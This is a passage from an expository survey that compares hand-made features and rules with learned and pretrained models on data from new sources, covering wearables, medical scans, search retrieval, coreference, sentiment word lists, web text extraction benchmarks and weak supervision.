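Mixup raised a ResNet's average score over the three unfamiliar tests from 65.0 to 66.5, still 3.5 points below logistic regression with hand-made features. Most of the improvement came from the test in which the ResNet trained on four datasets and was tested on the fifth. There it scored 71.2 with Mixup, close to the 71.9 of logistic regression. Mixup made no difference when the ResNet trained on only one dataset.

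Three of the other methods changed the scores on unfamiliar data by less than a point, although they seem to target shortcuts directly by penalising a network for relying on patterns that work differently across training sources. Bento and colleagues tried only a few settings for each method, so better tuning might have helped.

### Pretrained models of movement

Much larger models of wearable data have appeared since then. In *Self-supervised learning for human activity recognition*, Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network on wrist recordings from more than 100,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank health study. The recordings had no activity labels. The researchers instead trained the network to detect whether a program had reversed a recording, shuffled its parts or stretched it in time, which requires the network to learn something about how people normally move.

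The team tested the pretrained network on eight other datasets, along with the same network without pretraining and a random forest with hand-made features. Mean F1 was 0.76 for the pretrained network, 0.67 for the random forest and 0.57 for the network trained from scratch. The pretrained network beat both alternatives on all eight datasets, and the random forest beat the network trained from scratch on seven. Because the two networks had the same design, the difference between their scores is good evidence that pretraining helped.

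The study is weaker evidence about transfer, because Yuan and colleagues retrained each system on labelled data from the dataset they tested it on. It suggests that a pretrained network would be a good choice if the accounts office labelled some German invoices before switching its reader on, but not that the office could use its old reader unchanged. In a stricter version, the team froze the network's convolutional layers and retrained only the layers after them. The network still beat the random forest on six of the eight datasets, so its learned features transferred fairly well.

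Results were similar for skin-conductance data. In *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026), pretrained features beat generic hand-made ones in 14 of 15 experiments, some of which used devices from other manufacturers.

In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) came closer to a frozen test. Their pretrained model, Sensori, turns a day of wrist movement into 768 numbers. They fitted simple linear models to these numbers in the UK Biobank and applied them without refitting to three other groups. For telling men from women, the AUC was 0.996 in the UK Biobank, 0.988 in a study of older people in England, 0.976 in an American survey and 0.969 in a Chinese study. The pretraining data included the Chinese study but not the English or American ones. Age predictions transferred less evenly, and their correlation with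 true age was 0.84 in the UK Biobank, 0.85 in the English study and 0.68 in the American one.

The hand-made alternative in that test was very weak. It used only the mean and standard deviation of acceleration, which gave AUCs between 0.54 and 0.64 for predicting sex. The team compared Sensori with a fuller set of measures, including hourly steps and sleep, only within the UK Biobank. The average AUC over ten health questions there was 0.026 higher with the fuller set than with the two simple statistics, and 0.048 higher with Sensori.

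Other results from 2026 are less favourable. *Foundation models for movement data* (Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff, 2026) compared four pretrained models with four networks trained from scratch and found no consistent advantage for either group in activity recognition. The pretrained models performed better across seven sensor positions, with a mean AUC of 0.949 against 0.936, but again the models were retrained for each position. The study didn't include hand-made features.

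A model that isn't retrained can fail almost completely when the sensors are worn on a different part of the body. *HALO* (2026) tested pretrained models on the HARTH dataset, whose sensors sit on the back and thigh. The models had been trained on every activity in it, but the signals looked very different from their training signals. All the models that compare learned representations scored below 3%.

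Pretraining has therefore changed the result when some labels are available from the new source. These studies don't repeat the 2022 test by Bento and colleagues with pretrained features and a full set of hand-made features, both frozen before testing on the new dataset.

### Medical scans

In radiomics, researchers predict a diagnosis or outcome from measurements of a medical scan. The hand-engineered approach usually needs someone to outline the tumour first. A program then calculates the tumour's size, shape, brightness and texture from fixed formulas, and a classifier learns how much weight to give each measurement. Demircioğlu (2023), in *Are deep models in radiomics performing better than generic models?*, reviewed 69 studies that compared this approach with deep networks.

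| Where the test scans came from | Comparisons | Deep model better | Equal | Hand-made features better | Median gain in AUC from the deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital or centre | 66 | 49 | 4 | 13 | 0.045 |
| Another hospital or centre | 20 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 0.025 |

Unlike the networks in the activity tests, deep models kept an advantage on scans from other hospitals, although the median advantage was smaller. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the change of hospital, because most of the studies had no outside scans and the two medians come from different sets of studies.

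The individual results are also imprecise because the outside test groups had a median of 94 patients. If half the patients in a group that size have the condition, an AUC of 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction.

Demircioğlu warns about several biases, most of which probably favour the deep models. Many papers set out to show that deep learning is better. If the network does badly at first, its developers may keep working on it, while the hand-made system keeps its default settings and perhaps a single method of choosing features. If the network still loses, they may not publish, partly because they suspect they trained it wrongly. Some studies may also have let test data influence the choice of model. These biases could plausibly account for a gain of 0.025.

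On outside scans, pretrained networks had a median gain of 0.09 over hand-made features, compared with 0.01 for networks trained from scratch. Networks that supplied features to a separate classifier gained 0.09, compared with 0.02 for networks used end to end. This pattern favours pretraining over the other arguments for learning, but each figure comes from only about ten comparisons. The design choices also overlapped, since pretrained networks, for example, generally processed flat images, and flat-image networks did better than three-dimensional ones anyway.

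Changing the scanner's settings can be enough to create a new source. *Convolution kernel and iterative reconstruction affect the diagnostic performance of radiomics* describes how researchers reconstructed CT images of lung tumours in six ways, trained a model on each version and tested it on the others. On the same test images, the models' AUCs differed significantly in 8 comparisons for hand-made features and 33 for deep learning, so the networks were more sensitive to the setting of their training images. But *Generalization optimizing machine learning to improve CT scan radiomics* reports that learned features did better than a standard hand-made set for lung cancer patients at four institutions, after the team had corrected for differences between sites and searched for settings that transferred well.

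### Search: BM25 against learned retrieval

Search provides a test of a formula that needs no training at all. BM25 gives a document D the score

Σ IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b|D|/L)),

summed over the words t in the query. Here f is how often the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length and L is the average length. People choose the constants k and b. IDF is larger for rarer words. In a collection of 10,000 documents, it is about 6.9 for a word found in 10 of them and 0.7 for a word found in half.

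In 2021 Nandan Thakur and colleagues published BEIR, a collection of 18 search datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and climate claims. They tested retrievers trained mostly on MS MARCO, a large set of questions from the Bing search engine, on the other datasets without further training. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which is higher when more relevant documents appear in the first ten results and when those documents rank nearer the top.

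On MS MARCO, the learned retriever TAS-B scored 0.408 and BM25 scored 0.228. On the other datasets, TAS-B averaged 2.8% below BM25, and another learned retriever, ANCE, was 7.4% below. The best system, which used BM25 to find 100 candidates and a network to reorder them, averaged 11% above BM25 alone.

BM25 succeeds partly because it recalculates how rare each word is in every new collection, although its formula stays fixed. "Patient" is an informative word in a general search engine but nearly useless in a medical archive, and BM25 adjusts to this without any labels. TAS-B, by contrast, learned which words matter from Bing questions.

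The test was somewhat unfair to the learned retrievers. People had often judged only documents found by older, word-matching systems, and unjudged documents were scored as irrelevant. When Thakur and colleagues added the missing relevance judgments for a COVID-19 collection, some learned retrievers gained several points, while BM25's score hardly changed.

Pretraining later reversed the ranking. In 2022 Liang Wang and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their retriever E5 beat BM25 on BEIR without any labelled search data, after training on about 270 million pairs of related texts from the web. By 2025 the best retrievers averaged above 60 out of 100 on BEIR, while BM25 was in the low 40s. But many of them had trained on the training portions of BEIR's datasets, so these scores no longer measure transfer. On BRIGHT, a 2024 benchmark whose questions need reasoning to connect them to the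 right document, a model that scored 59.0 on the usual datasets scored 18.3, and BM25 scored about 14.5. BRIGHT's questions are harder for every system, so the new source isn't the only reason for the drop.

### What one vector can't represent

Most learned retrievers represent each document as a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and rank documents by multiplying each document's vector with the query's vector. In 2025 Orion Weller and colleagues proved that this limits which combinations of documents a search can return, no matter how the retriever learned its vectors.

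In the simplest case, each vector is a single number. Suppose three documents have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A query with a positive number ranks them 3, 2, 1, and a query with a negative number ranks them 1, 2, 3. The top two are always 3 and 2 or 1 and 2, so no query can return 1 and 3, even if those are the two right answers. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but for any fixed length, a large enough collection has some combinations that no query can return.

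Weller and colleagues then built a dataset called LIMIT to test this. Its 50,000 documents describe what fictional people like, and its 1,000 queries are questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has two correct documents, and together the queries cover nearly every pair from a group of 46 documents. The single-vector retrievers found fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results, while BM25 found over 90%.

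The theorem doesn't fully explain this failure. The researchers adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, without any text, and estimated that vectors of length 4,096 could represent every pair from a collection of about 250 million documents. LIMIT is far smaller, so existing retrievers evidently don't learn to use the full capacity of their vectors, and training on similar examples hardly helped. LIMIT also suits BM25 very well, because the query contains the exact word that identifies the answer.

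The limit also does not apply to learned representations in general. A retriever that keeps a separate vector for each word did much better than single-vector retrievers, and a large language model that read all 46 relevant documents at once answered every query correctly.

### Coreference: rules and memorised words

Coreference resolution means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, for example that "the supplier", "Hansen Tools" and "it" all refer to one company. It is one of the few tasks in which researchers have compared explicit rules with neural networks on data from a new source. Stanford University's rule-based system applies its most reliable rules first, such as linking identical names, and then less reliable ones, such as linking a pronoun to a nearby noun of the same gender and number.

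In 2017 Nafise Moosavi and Michael Strube compared the rule-based system with learned systems. A neural system was far more accurate than the rules on the standard test documents, which came from the same collection as the training documents. On a separate set of annotated Wikipedia articles, the neural system did only about as well as the rules.

Moosavi and Strube traced the problem to features based on particular words. Many pairs of expressions that referred to the same thing in the test documents had also done so in the training documents. A system could therefore do well by remembering these pairs, without learning in general when expressions refer to the same thing. The rules did not rely on remembered pairs, so switching to another source would hurt them less.

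The same researchers reported a partial remedy in 2018. They selected the most informative combinations of grammatical features, such as the type of expression and its role in the sentence, and gave these to a neural system, which improved its accuracy on the Wikipedia articles. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues tested newer networks on eight datasets and found that training on several together helped the networks on datasets they had not been trained on.

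Some of the apparent failures come from differences in how the datasets were labelled. Ian Porada and colleagues argued in 2024 that coreference datasets disagree about what counts as coreference, so a low score on a new dataset can mean that the system follows a different definition. The accounts office could likewise mistake a difference in definition for a system failure if the German business records amounts before tax and the office's own staff record them after tax.

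### Word lists and clinical rules that did fail

In a well-known case from finance, a hand-built word list failed on text it wasn't designed for. For years, researchers measured the tone of company reports by counting words that the Harvard psychological dictionary classed as negative. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald checked the dictionary on about 50,000 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Almost three-quarters of the negative words it counted were not negative in a financial context. "Tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability" were among the most common of these.

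Some of the words also worked as shortcuts. "Mine" and "cancer" are on the negative list, but in an annual report they mostly identify a mining company or a drug company. A researcher could find a link between negative words and share prices that came from differences between industries. Nobody had trained the dictionary on data, so shortcuts can occur without learning.

Loughran and McDonald's remedy was another word list, made by people who had examined the words in actual reports. So the failure shows that a list can depend on the subject it was written for, but not that learning would have done better.

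In 2021, Wouter van Atteveldt and colleagues compared sentiment dictionaries with learned systems on Dutch headlines about the economy. None of the existing dictionaries came close to acceptable accuracy. Deep learning did substantially better, though worse than people. But the learned systems had trained on labelled examples of similar news, while the dictionaries came from elsewhere. The comparison is realistic for someone who has labels, but it doesn't test both methods, unchanged, on data from a new source.

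Medical records allow a more even test. Software that searches them has to distinguish "shows signs of pneumonia" from "no signs of pneumonia". NegEx, a widely used rule system, looks for phrases such as "no signs of" and marks the medical terms near them as negated. Published scores were so high that many people considered the problem solved.

Stephen Wu and colleagues tested this belief in 2014 on four collections of clinical text from different sources. Rules and a learned system both did worse on collections that had not been used to develop or train them. The annotation guidelines, the kinds of medical terms, the amount of data and the wording around the terms each contributed to the drop, but none fully explained it. Combining all the available sources didn't reliably solve the problem. The most dependable remedy was to label some text from the new source or, perhaps, to revise the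 rules for it.

This confirms that rules can fail to transfer to data from another source, but the learned system had the same problem. The evidence doesn't support the claim that poor transfer is specific to rules.

### Stable assumptions and varied sources

Every feature relies on an assumption, stated or not, and the feature transfers to a new source if the assumption is true there. The magnitude of acceleration transfers between devices because rotating the sensor doesn't change it. BM25 works in a new archive if relevant documents use the query's words. The Harvard dictionary relies on words having the same tone everywhere, which is false for "liability".

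Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, give a formal version of this condition. Let S be the information available, φ(S) the features computed from it and Y the answer. Write P for probabilities at the old source and P′ for those at the new one. Then

P(Y | φ(S)) = P′(Y | φ(S))

if the features preserve everything that directly determines the answer, and if the way it determines the answer stays the same. The inputs themselves may become more or less common. For an invoice, the amount due follows from the total and the deposit in Germany as it does in Britain, even if German customers pay deposits more often. The position of the amount on the page has no such guarantee, because it depends on the habits of whoever designed the form.

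Malarkkan and colleagues present the condition as a standard idea and list ways it can fail, such as an unmeasured cause. The condition itself doesn't favour people or networks. A person can use the rules of accounting to choose features that meet it, but a network trained on a single source may be unable to distinguish a stable pattern from a local one.

Varied sources can provide that information. In a 2022 study by Bento and colleagues, training on four datasets instead of one raised the score on a new dataset by 21 points for logistic regression with hand-made features and by 19 for the base network. Switching between hand-made and learned features changed the score by five points or less on those tests. Four datasets also contain more data than one, so quantity may explain part of the gain.

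Hasthanasombat and colleagues tried to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity by adding only 128 windows from three people in a second dataset. Average accuracy on a third dataset improved for all three models, but significantly, in the statistical sense, for only one. Variety seems to matter in pretraining too. Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Inertia-1*, pretrained motion models on up to 18.2 million hours of recordings and found that increasing the amount and diversity of data gave steadier gains than increasing model size.

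A rule writer benefits from variety for the same reason. Ten invoices from each of twenty companies in several countries would show the rule writer that some companies use a decimal comma, which 200 invoices from a single British company would not.

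## A comparison followed over ten years: extracting the main text of web pages

Most tests on new data compare the two approaches at a single date, but between 2015 and 2026 researchers repeatedly tested programs that extract the main text of web pages. These programs separate the main text from menus, advertisements, cookie notices and footers, which researchers call boilerplate. Search engines need the main text for their indexes, and developers of language models need it as training data. According to the leaderboard of the Web Content Extraction Benchmark, boilerplate makes up roughly 80% of a typical page.

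Web text arrives as characters, so there are no misread letters. Extraction is difficult because the same kind of element can be content on one page and boilerplate on another, and because millions of separately designed sites create exceptions.

### How rules and networks find the main text

Web pages consist of nested HTML elements, each with a tag such as "p" for a paragraph or "footer". Many elements also have a class name that the site's developer chose, such as "comment".

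A heuristic extractor splits the page into blocks and scores each one on a few quantities. Text density compares the amount of text with the number of tags. Link density is the share of the words that are inside links. Tag and class names count for or against a block. Suppose a simple rule keeps a block if it has at least 15 words and fewer than a third of them are in links. On a tool supplier's help page, it might give these results:

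| Block | Words | Share in links | Rule's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 12 | 100% | Drop | Drop |
| Paragraph on replacing a drill chuck | 80 | 5% | Keep | Keep |
| Copyright notice | 25 | 8% | Keep | Drop |
| "Thanks, that worked" | 3 | 0% | Drop | Depends on the page |

A programmer can fix the third row by dropping everything under a "footer" tag, at least on sites that use the tag. The fourth row is harder because readers' comments may count as boilerplate below a news article but are the main content of a forum.

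Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, describe several widely used extractors. jusText scores blocks by length, link density and the frequency of common words such as "the". Resiliparse applies simple rules about tags and text patterns, and its code is very fast. Trafilatura combines many rules and can fall back on jusText. Boilerpipe passes hand-made text features to learned decision trees, so it is a version 2 system, although some comparisons class it as rule-based and others as machine learning.

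*Boilerplate Removal using a Neural Sequence Labeling Model* (Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla, 2020) describes BoilerNet, a network that learns its own features. Its only inputs for each block are the common words in the block and the number of times each common HTML tag encloses it. The network turns these into a learned representation. Recurrent layers then pass over the blocks in both directions, so each block's final representation also depends on its neighbours. The last layer outputs the probability that the block is content. The network can learn something similar to link density from the link tags, without anyone defining that feature by hand. It could also learn to keep a three-word reply between two long forum posts.

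### Rules written for an earlier web

In *Web Content Extraction*, Weninger, Palacios and colleagues (2018) measured how well extractors keep working as web design changes. They collected 1,000 pages from ten news sites, 25 per site from each of 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015, and ran extractors published between 2001 and 2015 on all the pages. The table gives the precision of some of these extractors, in percent.

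| Extractor and year of publication | Pages from 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all text | 46 | 38 | 26 | 20 |
| BTE (2001) | 76 | 58 | 34 | 21 |
| Content Code Blurring (2008) | 85 | 66 | 44 | 23 |
| Boilerpipe (2010) | 94 | 92 | 79 | 83 |
| Eatiht (2015) | 82 | 82 | 94 | 88 |

By 2015, BTE was hardly more precise than a program that keeps every word. It still found 85% of the main text, but it no longer removed much of the clutter.

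The task also became harder, since the share of boilerplate rose from 54% to 80% (first row). That can't explain the whole decline, because Boilerpipe's precision fell much less on the same pages. Its recall fell more, from 86% to 69%.

Weninger and colleagues concluded that extractors quickly become obsolete and that only the 2015 group held steady. That group contains only one program, Eatiht, whose developer, Palacios, also labelled the test pages. On the 2015 pages, Eatiht's precision of 88% and recall of 63% were about as good as Boilerpipe's 83% and 69%.

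Learning from a site's own pages didn't prevent the decay. RoadRunner compares several pages from one site, finds the template they share and extracts whatever varies. It succeeded on each set of 25 pages but did very poorly on pages from the same site five years later. Weninger and colleagues could include it in the comparison only by testing it on the pages it had learned from.

Rules are also easy to replace. HTML5, a newer version of the language, introduced an "article" tag. A rule that takes the text inside that tag had a precision of 57% and a recall of 67% on the pages from 2015, making it far more precise than the early extractors. The study shows that old rules become less accurate over time, but it didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show that one would stay accurate for longer.

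### A network trained on 50 pages

Leonhardt and colleagues argued that hand-made features suit only the kind of pages they were designed for, such as those from a certain period. The main system they compared theirs with, Web2Text, was itself a neural network, but it received 128 hand-made features for each block. They tested the systems on CleanEval, a collection from 2007, and on new pages found through popular Google searches of 2017. The table gives F1 for content blocks, using the better of two versions of Web2Text.

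| System | CleanEval, 2007 | Google searches, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerpipe | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Readability, the rules behind Firefox's reader view | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Web2Text | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| BoilerNet | 0.87 | 0.78 |

BoilerNet's near-tie on the old pages and its lead on the new ones fit the argument. But BoilerNet had trained on 50 pages from the 2017 collection, while Boilerpipe had trained only on news articles and Readability's rules were unchanged. The second column therefore shows how well a network does after training on newly labeled pages from the same collection, which is easier than handling pages from another source without retraining. The test set had only 100 pages.

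Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test in *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms*. They tested 14 extractors on 3,985 pages from eight existing datasets and scored each output by the sequences of words it shared with the correct text. Readability had the highest median F1, Trafilatura the second highest and BoilerNet the lowest. BoilerNet also came last on the most cluttered pages.

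The ranking depended on the pages tested and the statistic used. On the least cluttered pages, Web2Text came first, and a simple converter that strips the tags beat half of the extractors. Trafilatura's documentation cites the same study as ranking it first among single tools, which is true by mean score but not by median.

Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that deep neural models did "rather poorly (so far)". They named Readability, Trafilatura and DOM Distiller as the most robust extractors, though they class DOM Distiller as machine learning. Their ranking is more credible than most because their own extractor, Resiliparse, ranked only ninth.

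The result is weak evidence against learned features in general. Leonhardt and colleagues had trained BoilerNet on about 50 pages, and we would expect hand-designed features to do better with so few examples. Most of the datasets were also old and consisted largely of news articles, the type of page that rule designers had studied most.

### A pretrained model and a million labelled pages

The next learned extractor had far more data and a pretrained model to start from. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dripper*, describe a system that later tests call MinerU-HTML. It works in three steps:

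1. Hand-written code deletes scripts, headers, sidebars and most attributes, then groups what remains into numbered blocks. This shortens the average page from 44,591 tokens to 6,961.
2. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block "main" or "other". The software blocks every other answer.
3. A program copies the "main" blocks from the original page.

Because the model only chooses between two labels, it can't add text that isn't on the page. The team trained it on 986,442 pages selected for variety in layout and format. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied the labels.

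Liu and colleagues built a test set, WebMainBench, of 7,809 human-annotated pages. They scored each extractor by the five-word sequences its output shared with the correct text. Dripper reached an F1 of 0.878 and Trafilatura 0.640. The best rule-based extractor, magic-html, reached 0.714. On forums and similar conversations, Dripper scored 0.854 and Trafilatura 0.577.

Pretraining probably explains much of the change since BoilerNet. When the team trained the same model on only 2,000 labelled pages, it scored 0.788, higher than all the rule-based extractors. Training on the other 984,000 pages as well added nine points. Large models that received instructions but no training on the task scored higher still when they replaced the small model in step 2, from 0.898 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.910 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The team didn't train a version of Dripper without pretraining, which would have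 isolated the effect of pretraining.

Smaller pretrained models need training on the task. In *news-crawler-LM* (2026), a study of news pages, models given only instructions, even one with 32 billion parameters, did substantially worse than rule libraries. After training on the task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters roughly matched the rules, and the study's own trained model beat them.

Dripper's lead over Trafilatura was much smaller on older pages. On a version of the collection that Bevendorff and colleagues put together, Dripper scored 0.816 and Trafilatura 0.783, a lead of three points, compared with 24 on WebMainBench. An earlier version of Dripper, which Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *AICC*, led by 18 points on WebMainBench and by less than two on the older collection.

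### Seven types of page

A newer benchmark suggests where such differences come from. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) contains 2,008 pages, collected between September 2025 and March 2026 and sorted into seven types. The leading extractor, rs-trafilatura, is Foley's own. It uses a set of learned decision trees to identify the type of page, then extracts the text with hand-written rules for that type. The table gives F1 on the 1,497 development pages, based on the words that the output shares with the correct text, regardless of order.

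| Type and number of pages | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura | ReaderLM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles (793) | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| Documentation (91) | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.888 | 0.776 |
| Services (165) | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.751 | 0.708 |
| Forums (113) | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.575 | 0.589 |
| Product grids (117) | 0.713 | 0.506 | 0.518 | 0.415 |
| Lists of summaries (99) | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
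| Single products (119) | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.562 | 0.464 |
| All pages | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.741 |
| Milliseconds per page | 44 | 1,570 | 97 | 10,410 |

The first three extractors are within a point of one another on articles, so a benchmark of news pages would show hardly any difference between rules and a network. On forums, MinerU-HTML leads Trafilatura by 22 points. Many rules discard elements with "comment" in their class name as clutter, which removes the posts.

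But a programmer can fix that error once something has identified the page as a forum. With separate rules for forums, rs-trafilatura does as well as the network, whose small leads on forums and lists are well within the margin of error. Of the seven page types, MinerU-HTML beats Trafilatura's general rules on five, and rs-trafilatura beats MinerU-HTML on five. The learned part of rs-trafilatura makes a single decision per page, and rules do the extraction.

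Foley attributes the networks' weakness on other page types to training data dominated by articles. That may be true of ReaderLM-v2, a larger model that rewrites the whole page as formatted text. It is less convincing for MinerU-HTML, since Liu and colleagues chose its training pages for variety. On product pages, the hand-written first step may also be a cause. Many shops put the product description in structured data for search engines, usually inside a script element, and this step deletes scripts before the model receives the page.

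Foley had also tuned rs-trafilatura on these development pages, so its three-point lead over MinerU-HTML does not come from a fair comparison. The way the correct answers were prepared may have helped it too. A language model drafted them, further model passes reviewed them, and Foley made the final checks, rechecking pages where the best extractor scored badly. Such checks more often correct errors in the answers that lowered the best extractor's score than errors that lowered its rivals' scores.

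Another 511 pages were held out from tuning. On these, rs-trafilatura scored 0.903 and Trafilatura 0.841, so rs-trafilatura kept its lead over the general rules. Foley didn't run MinerU-HTML or ReaderLM-v2 on the full held-out set, citing the computing required, so the main result about rules and networks has not been confirmed on that set.

The leaderboard has a partial result from a combined system, which uses MinerU-HTML for the roughly 8% of pages where rs-trafilatura has low confidence. It scored 0.910 on the held-out pages, 0.007 higher than rs-trafilatura alone. If all of the gain came from those pages, of which there were roughly 40, MinerU-HTML scored about 0.09 higher on them. The benefit depends on the page type, because MinerU-HTML makes the results worse on product pages and grids.

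### The effect of the benchmark and the purpose

ReaderLM-v2 scored 0.228 on WebMainBench, the lowest of any system, and 0.741 on WCXB, where it beat seven rule-based extractors. The two benchmarks use different pages and different scoring. WebMainBench requires runs of five words to match and checks some formatting, while WCXB ignores word order.

The makers of a benchmark also tend to have built the system that leads it, as with BoilerNet on the 2017 pages, Dripper on WebMainBench and rs-trafilatura on WCXB. The comparison by Bevendorff and colleagues is the exception. This pattern can arise without dishonesty because "main text" has no agreed definition. A team that has decided whether it includes comments, author names or reference lists will build both the extractor and the answer key to match.

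One way around the problem is to judge the extracted text by how well language models trained on it perform. Liu and colleagues trained two models, each with a billion parameters, one on text from Dripper and the other on text from Trafilatura. The Dripper model averaged 50.8% on 13 tests and the Trafilatura model 49.7%. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study from another university, similarly compared Dripper with three rule-based extractors, applying the same filters after each. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the scores from all four extractors were within 0.003 of one another, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores varied by more than that between repeated training runs of a smaller model, so the choice of extractor made no detectable difference.

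Li and colleagues compared three rule-based extractors and found that none was consistently best on standard language tests. But when they added web pages with tables to the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model, it answered 11.9% of questions about tables correctly with Resiliparse's text and 3.7% with Trafilatura's. The choice of extractor also affected which pages passed identical filters, and 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one of the three. For collecting training text, combining the extractors was more useful than finding the best one, and yielded up to 71% more text.

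### The cost of running a model on every page

MinerU-HTML needs a GPU, while most of the rules run on an ordinary processor in under a tenth of a second per page. Estimates of its speed vary. Foley measured 1.57 seconds per page (about 0.64 pages per second) on an A100, a data-centre GPU, while Liu and colleagues report 3.08 pages per second on the same type. The ReScraper study processed 18 million pages in 1,366 GPU hours on a newer GPU, or about 3.7 pages per second.

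An accounts office that reads 500 web pages a day can choose on accuracy alone, because even at the slowest of these speeds the computing takes 13 minutes. Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies most web text for language models, has about 300 billion pages. At 3.08 pages per second, one A100 would need roughly 3,100 years to process them.

Ma and colleagues reduced the GPU time needed by turning the network's decisions into rules. Most sites generate their pages from templates, so the team grouped pages with the same structure and ran the model on one page from each group. A program then converted the model's labels into rules that give the positions of the elements to keep, and applied them to the rest of the group without a GPU. Common Crawl has about 1.2 billion such groups, so only 0.4% of pages need the model, which would take about 12 GPU years at the same speed. Rules therefore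 process more than 99% of the pages, even though Ma and colleagues argue for learning.

### Settings that a language model writes for each publisher

*PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) uses a language model in a similar way for news publishers. GPT-5.4 receives a few sample pages, usually five, from a publisher. It identifies the elements that hold the article and those to leave out, then combines its findings into one set of settings for that publisher. A fixed program applies the settings to every later page without using the model again.

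The test used 71 articles from 16 publishers, which came from the developers of Fundus, a library in which programmers have written a separate parser for each publisher. Scores are F1 for word sequences shared between the extracted text and the correct text.

| System | Type | F1 | Publishers on which it ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus | Rules that people wrote for each publisher | 0.980 | 12 |
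| PACE | Settings that a model wrote for each publisher | 0.976 | 11 |
| Trafilatura | General rules | 0.954 | 5 |
| BTE | General rules from 2001 | 0.875 | 1 |
| BoilerNet | Network with learned features | 0.873 | 0 |

PACE and Fundus are effectively tied, since a difference of 0.004 is meaningless on 71 pages. PACE's lead over Trafilatura is also small, though PACE ranked near the top for many more publishers. Unlike Trafilatura, it had seen pages from each publisher beforehand. The pretrained model replaced the programmer who would otherwise write the settings. The test didn't include MinerU-HTML, so it doesn't show whether a current network would have done better on the same pages.

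The table also suggests that old verdicts on extractors may not hold. BTE, which Weninger and colleagues had found nearly useless on news pages from 2015, did slightly better here than a neural network published 19 years later. All the test pages were news articles, the type on which extractors differ least. For tables on other sites, PACE scored 0.929 and Trafilatura 0.461, but GPT-5.4 had written both PACE's settings and the reference answers.

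Liu and Srikanth tested PACE at one point in time. Its settings depend on a publisher's current page design, as RoadRunner's templates did, so a redesign could suddenly make them fail. Repairing them would take a few new sample pages and another run of the model, but somebody would first have to notice the failure.

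## Combining rules with learning, and having language models write the rules

Systems that combine rules with learning include the web extractor that sends only doubtful pages to a network, the motion-sensor networks that also received hand-made features, and PACE. Rules can also correct a network's output or label its training data, and a language model can write the rules.

### Rules that fill a network's gaps

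*Key Information Extraction in Purchase Documents using Deep Learning and Rule-based Corrections* (Arroyo, Yebes and colleagues, 2022) describes rules added to a system that reads photographed receipts and invoices for the company NielsenIQ. A network tags words as part of a product's description, code, quantity or price, and a later step groups the words that belong to one product. If a product has no price, a rule takes the largest decimal number among its untagged words. Other rules take the largest whole number for a missing code and the smallest for a missing quantity. The rules never change a tag that the network has assigned.

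These simple rules raised the F1 for prices from 73.1 to 87.1. For whole products, which count as correct only if every tag is right, F1 rose from 65.1 to 78.3, and from 24.2 to 35.1 when the score includes OCR and grouping errors. The comparison slightly favours the rules, because they use the grouping, which the network didn't have. A network given the grouping might have learned some of the same corrections.

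### Rules that label the training data

Weak supervision means training a model on labels from cheap, unreliable sources instead of labelling each example by hand. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used system for this. Its users write labelling functions, which are rules that return a label or nothing. One rule for finding chemicals that cause diseases checks whether the word "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and nothing if the word is absent.

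Snorkel estimates how accurate each rule is without knowing any right answers. Suppose three rules, A, B and C, judge whether an amount is the amount due, and their mistakes are independent. If rule i is right with probability aᵢ, then for any two rules

(share of agreements) − (share of disagreements) = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of amounts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and A is right 90% of the time, assuming it beats guessing. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Snorkel's model is more general because it allows rules to return nothing, but it also learns from agreements and disagreements.

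A rule with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C. If A returns "yes" and the others return "no", a majority vote gives "no". The weighted sum is −0.04, which corresponds to a 49% probability of "yes" if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Snorkel trains the network on this probability, so a case on which the rules conflict doesn't push the network towards a confident answer.

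The estimates can go badly wrong if the rules make the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues give an example with five identical rules that are right half the time and five independent rules that are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten rules are independent estimates that the identical rules are always right and the others are no better than guessing. Snorkel therefore also looks for rules that depend on one another, such as several variants of one text pattern.

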